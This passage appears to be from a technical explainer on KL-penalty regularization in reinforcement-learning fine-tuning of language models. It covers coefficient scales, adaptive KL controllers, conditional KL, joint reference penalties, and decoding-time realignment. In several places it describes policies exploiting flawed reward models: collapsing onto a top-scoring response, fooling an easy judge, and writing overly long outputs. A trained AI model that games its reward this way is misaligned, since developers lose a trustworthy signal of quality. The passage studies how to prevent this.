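where γ sets the strength. The added term lowers the squared size of the gradient. In one setup, it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small cost compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

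The method outperformed a KL penalty on grade-school math problems with an easily fooled judge, as it had on general instructions. Accuracy reached 41.0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy and 67.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one, about 17 and 12 percentage points higher than with a KL penalty. The method helped even when a rule checked the answers. On harder math problems, accuracy was 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without regularization. Without regularization, accuracy on the hardest questions peaked early and then declined, while accuracy on the easiest kept improving.

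Gradient regularization performed best in two of the three runs of the full general-instructions pipeline. Resets performed best in the third, which used the most accurate reward model, one with fewer weaknesses to exploit.

None of this gives the policy a target distribution with varied responses. As the policy settles on the single highest-scoring response, the gradient of the expected reward approaches zero, and so does the extra penalty. A fully trained policy could therefore still collapse onto that response. Any protection the method offers depends on the path the policy takes during training and when training stops, whereas a KL penalty also changes the policy that training converges toward.

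### Drift over long training

Random variation in the updates can reduce variety even among answers that earn the same reward. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect for rewards of 0 or 1. The target in that analysis is the distribution of the current policy's correct answers, not π*, so it can change as the policy does. An ideal update would multiply the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, which would leave that distribution unchanged.

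In practice, each update uses a limited sample, in which some correct answers appear more often than others by chance. Suppose a policy gives two correct answers equal probability, and a noisy update moves it to 60/40 or 40/60 with equal chance. The average probability of each answer is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.673 nats in both cases. The next update samples from the changed policy, so nothing pulls it back to the original proportions, and these drops in entropy can accumulate.

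Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls at each step of a simplified process in which the model repeatedly trains on its own samples. The proof requires entropy to be a concave function of the parameters along the update (its graph bends downward). With two answers and a single logit, this condition fails once either answer has a probability above about 82%. The theorem is therefore a better explanation of how a decline in entropy can start than of a complete collapse.

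Their experiments are consistent with this account. Methods that subtract a baseline from the reward to reduce the noise in each update slowed the fall in entropy while reaching a similar training reward. This mechanism operates in addition to the covariance effect behind entropy collapse.

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference opposes the drift. When an answer's probability falls below its share under π*, its net reward rises above the average, and later updates favor it if the policy still samples it. But the usual penalty also discourages improvement. Suppose the reference model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and training raises them to 0.54 and 0.36. The ratio between them is unchanged, but the divergence from the reference is 0.37 nats because wrong answers have become rarer.

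Conditional KL, the remedy from Huang and colleagues, penalizes only changes in the proportions among correct answers, so its penalty in this example is zero. For each correct response in a sampled group, the algorithm takes the log-ratio to the reference model, subtracts the average log-ratio of the group's correct responses, and penalizes the difference. Wrong responses receive no KL penalty. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, conditional KL at a coefficient of 1 preserved about as much variety among correct answers as ordinary KL at 0.3, with consistently higher accuracy. After 20 passes through the training data, models trained without a penalty did better on problems like those in training but collapsed on a much harder competition set.

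Conditional KL needs a clear division between right and wrong responses. A learned reward model gives a continuous score, so a developer would have to choose a threshold, and any bad response that scored above it would count as correct.

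## How is the coefficient set in practice, and why do some systems omit the penalty?

Published KL coefficients range from zero to a few tenths. The table gives examples, with the details needed to interpret them. Two rows use recent sources. He, Qu and colleagues (2026) penalize departure from two models at once in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*. *Lecture 10* of Lambert's post-training course summarizes several training recipes from 2026.

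| Training run | Coefficient | Scale of the reward | KL counted over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 0.1 | Mean 0, variance 1 on the starting model's text | Whole response, up to 75 tokens |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 0.03 | Same | Same |
| Ziegler and colleagues, style tasks | Adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats | Same | Whole response, 24 tokens |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 0.01 to 0.02 worked best | Log-odds, shifted so that demonstrations average 0 | Every token, adding up to the whole response |
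| *Unpacking DPO and PPO* | 0.05, or 0.0325 with a 70-billion-parameter reward model | Differs between reward models | Every token, adding up to the whole response |
| He and colleagues | 0.05 | Standardized within each batch | Whole response, split between two models |
| GLM-5, Kimi K3 and TMax, according to Lambert | 0 | Irrelevant without a penalty | None |

### Why the raw numbers can't be compared

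Only the ratio r/β affects the target. Ziegler and colleagues scale rewards to a standard deviation of 1, so with a β of 0.1, a reward advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000. The InstructGPT rewards are log-odds, and their spread depends on the reward model. If their standard deviation were 2, a coefficient of 0.02 would correspond to 0.01 on Ziegler and colleagues' scale. The two penalties would then differ by a factor of ten, although the published coefficients differ by a factor of five.

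Normalizing rewards within each batch makes the penalty's effective strength change during training. He and colleagues subtract the average reward for each prompt and divide by the batch's standard deviation, σ, so their coefficient of 0.05 acts like 0.05σ on the original rewards. If the rewards in a batch become more alike as training proceeds, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens, even though β stays fixed.

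The effect of β also depends on response length and on whether the log-ratio is summed or averaged over tokens. For a 200-token response, subtracting β times the sum from the reward gives a penalty 200 times as large as subtracting β times the average. With the sum, the same β penalizes longer responses more. If a policy drifts by 0.05 nats per token and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.12 for a 24-token response and 5 for a 1,000-token one, while the reward stays on the same scale.

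*Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports that results varied little across reward models with different score ranges. Since the score range changes the effective coefficient, either a fairly wide range of coefficients worked about equally well, or training stopped well short of its targets. Lowering the coefficient, β, helped with the 70-billion-parameter reward models but not with smaller ones, which the paper explains by saying that better reward models are harder to overoptimize. The reliability of the reward is therefore a better guide to setting β than another team's published value.

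### From a coefficient to a number of nats

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β during training:

e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

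Suppose the target KL is 6 nats and the policy has reached 12. The relative error is 1, but the limit reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 adjustments to double.

With a controller, the developer chooses how many nats of divergence to allow, and the controller adjusts the coefficient to meet that target. In the four-response example from earlier sections, a target of 3.15 nats leads to a β of 0.5. If all the rewards doubled, the controller would settle at a β of 1 and the policy would be the same. The effect of a target in nats therefore doesn't depend on the scale of the reward, though it still depends on the length of the response. Ten nats is 0.42 nats per token over 24 tokens, but 0.01 over 1,000 tokens.

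The final coefficient also indicates whether a larger KL budget would help. At the target distribution, each further nat of divergence adds β to the expected reward, so a run that settles at a β of 0.02 would gain very little from a larger budget. This assumes that the policy has reached the target. On an artificial sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each divergence by sampling from the original model and reweighting the samples. Their policies fell well short of that reward after 2 million training samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

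A controller can also fail if the target divergence is too large. In the four-response example, no policy scores higher than one that always gives response 4, which has a divergence of 4.61 nats. A controller with a target of 6 nats would keep lowering β until the penalty was negligible and the policy had collapsed onto response 4.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports the opposite problem. It ran PPO with a controller that started the KL coefficient at 0.05, and midway through training the reward began to fall. The policy had already moved far from the original model, and the penalty had grown large enough to outweigh the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward but diverged much further from the original model. A controller reacts only after the divergence has changed, so it can overshoot in this way.

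Controllers have since become less common. According to Lambert, practitioners have returned to a small fixed coefficient or, in many reasoning recipes, no penalty. A rewrite of TRL, a widely used training library, removed its controller, and the open-instruct codebase uses a fixed β of 0.05.

Developers can also use the divergence to choose among finished runs. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) searched over starting coefficients from 0.2 to 0.4, used a controller to adjust them during training, and discarded every run that ended above 20 nats. In the researchers' experience, larger divergences went with repetitive text that exploited the reward. The same rule can select a checkpoint within one run, which amounts to early stopping. But the right cutoff depends on the task and response length, and a low divergence doesn't guarantee good text.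 *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) instead chose coefficients of 0.02 and 0.03 because they showed some improvement on a gold reward model. This tests quality more directly, but it requires a better measure of quality than the training reward.

### Penalizing distance from two models

He and colleagues argue that PPO's two restraints, the KL penalty toward the initial model, π₀, and the clipping of each update around the current policy, π_t, increasingly conflict as training proceeds, because the policy must stay in the shrinking region that is close to both models. They put both restraints into one objective:

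expected advantage − β × [α × KL(π ‖ π₀) + (1 − α) × KL(π ‖ π_t)]

Here α is the share of the penalty that refers to the initial model, and has nothing to do with an entropy bonus. The two penalties are equivalent to a single one toward a blend of the models, and each round's target is

π_{t+1}(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x)^α × π_t(y | x)^(1−α) × exp(A(x, y) / β)

where A, the advantage, is the reward minus the prompt's average.

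If the rewards stay fixed and every round reaches its target, each update multiplies the log-ratio between the policy and π₀ by (1 − α) and adds A/β. The log-ratio converges to A/(αβ), so the final policy is the standard target with a coefficient of αβ, which is 0.005 when α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. Under the joint penalty, β therefore controls the size of each step, while the final policy depends on the product αβ. When α is zero, the log-ratio has no limit, and the method amounts to resetting the reference model after every update.

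In a test on helpful dialogue, responses from ordinary PPO beat the initial model's in 80.9% of comparisons judged by a language model. Adding the second KL term raised this to 88.4%, and adding clipping as well raised it to 90.4%. In a method called DAR, He and colleagues then replaced reinforcement learning with weighted supervised training on the policy's own samples. Across three tasks, DAR won 92.4% of comparisons with the initial model, and GRPO won 85.2%. Most of the advantage came from Reddit summaries, where DAR won 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness, DAR won 85.8% and GRPO 85.5%.

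The results support DAR more firmly than they support the claim that conflicting restraints were the problem. DAR caps each training weight at 20. At β = 0.05, if the two models give a response similar probabilities, its weight reaches that cap when it scores just 0.15 standard deviations above average and falls to 0.05 when it scores the same amount below. In practice, DAR comes close to imitating every above-average response equally. The plot of reward against divergence by He and colleagues also makes DAR's movement look smaller than it is, because it measures DAR's divergence from the blended reference, which follows the policy, but measures the rival methods' divergence from the initial model.

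### Why reasoning systems dropped the penalty

Many systems trained on verifiable rewards have no reference penalty. Lambert's main explanation is that such rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models, which removes one of the two original reasons for the penalty. He reports that GLM-5's developers dropped it "to accelerate RL improvement" and that the recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his co-authors found that a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero.

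Long reasoning can make the KL penalty large even when the model needs to change only a little. If a model solves a problem in 20% of attempts, a policy that produces only its correct solutions has a divergence of ln 5, or 1.6 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.08, compared with a gain of 0.8 in expected reward, so the theory of the target suggests that a modest penalty should have little effect. But training also changes wording, length and style. If a 5,000-token solution drifts by 0.01 nats per token, its divergence is 50 nats and its penalty is 2.5, which exceeds the reward for a correct answer.

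In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) offer another reason why studies disagree about the penalty. They trained a one-layer transformer to write paths through a graph of 100 nodes, with a reward for every valid path. Without a penalty, accuracy on the training problems reached 100%, but the model eventually produced only one path for each pair of start and destination. As its paths became less varied, its accuracy on new problems declined. With a penalty, the model kept many different paths but made more mistakes in training, and a larger coefficient strengthened both effects.

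Wang and colleagues prove that when training settles, the probability of each possible next node is either zero or proportional to

original probability × exp(p / λ)

where p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path and λ is the KL coefficient. Suppose one node always leads to a valid path and all the others never do. At λ = 0.2, an original probability of 10% becomes 94%, but one of 0.01% becomes only 1.5%. Halving λ raises the second figure to 69%. The penalty therefore preserves useful alternatives when the original model is capable, and hinders learning when the model rarely takes the right step. The formula makes this account convincing for the small model, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether it explains the conflicting results from large ones.

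Even without an explicit penalty, reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model in research by Shenfeld and colleagues, which Lambert describes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook. The more a model diverged from its original on the new task, the more it forgot of earlier ones, with an R² of 0.96. This implicit restraint helps a model retain its skills, but the researchers didn't test whether it protects against a faulty reward.

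### Why regularization returned with tool use

Regularization returned with the training of models that use tools, but it targets a different source of drift. Large systems generate responses with separate software, often from slightly outdated weights, so the model that produced a sample differs from the one being trained. The algorithm corrects for this with the ratio of each token's probabilities under the two models. Over a long interaction, small differences can add up and make training unstable. If every token's log-probability differs by 0.001 in the same direction, the ratio for a 10,000-token response is e^10, or about 22,000. Lambert reports that TMax had no such instabilities when the model took fewer than 5 turns, and more of them beyond 10.

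PPO's usual limit on the probability ratio can be too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. Under a 20% limit, a rise from 0.001 to 0.003 is too large even though it moves only 0.2% of the total probability, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.75 is allowed even though it moves 15%. DPPO, a 2026 method, instead measures the change in probability and excludes a token from the update when that change is too large. GLM-5 and Kimi use their own rules to exclude tokens for which the two models' probabilities differ too much.

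These rules keep individual updates reliable, but they don't limit how far the policy can move from the original model overall. The model that generates the samples is regularly updated to match the policy, so many small permitted steps can add up to a large change.

### What carries over to learned reward models

Mismatches between the sampling and training software occur with any reward, so controls on them are also useful in RLHF. The argument for removing the reference penalty is much weaker there, because a learned reward model has errors that the policy can exploit. For example, when He and colleagues used a language model as the judge, reducing α steadily improved the scores and lengthened the responses. At α = 0, which still restrained each update but no longer held the policy near the initial model, the policy wrote unnecessarily long responses, and 8% of them lacked the end-of-response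 marker.

That agrees with the grade-school math experiments by Ackermann and colleagues, where a KL penalty helped only when the judge was easy to fool. A reasoning system's success without a penalty is therefore weak evidence that a system with a learned reward can also omit it. The case for a small coefficient is stronger, provided that the reward model is accurate or an independent measure of quality can show when training has gone too far.

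### Changing the coefficient after training

A developer who has trained a policy with one β can approximate other values without training again. This technique, Decoding-time Realignment, comes from a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues, whose result Lee and colleagues use to adjust β in ε-DPO. Dividing the coefficient by λ multiplies the exponent in the target formula by λ, so the new target can be written in terms of the old one:

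π*_{β/λ}(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x)^(1−λ) × π*_β(y | x)^λ

The formula no longer includes the reward. Setting λ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the trained policy. Values between 0 and 1 correspond to a stronger penalty than the one used in training, and values above 1 to a weaker one.

The formula is exact for complete responses if the trained policy has reached its target. Computing it for all possible responses is impractical, so the method applies it to each next token, using (1 − λ) times the reference model's logits plus λ times the trained model's. This is approximate because the best choice of an early token depends on all the ways the response might continue, and their combined value doesn't scale in proportion to 1/β.

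For example, suppose the reference model begins a response with A or B, each with probability 50%. After A, it is equally likely to produce an ending with reward 0 or one with reward 4. After B, the reward is always 3. The table shows how often the response begins with A when the trained policy exactly matches the target for β = 1.

| λ | Effective β | Exact target | Token-by-token method |
|---|---|---|---|
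| 0.5 | 2 | 48.3% | 54.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78.7% | 65.7% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 96.5% | 78.6% |

The approximation worsens as λ moves away from 1, and at λ = 0.5 it even favors the wrong first token. It is exact for the last token of a response, and for an earlier token if the choice of token doesn't affect the text that follows or the reward that text can receive.

A real policy may also be far from its target. The method then scales whatever changes training made, including any caused by early stopping or a biased penalty, and a λ above 1 magnifies them. It also requires running both models for every token. The extra computation is acceptable for comparing several penalty strengths before choosing one for a full training run. Values of λ between 0 and 1 are safer to try because they interpolate between two models whose behavior the developer can already observe.
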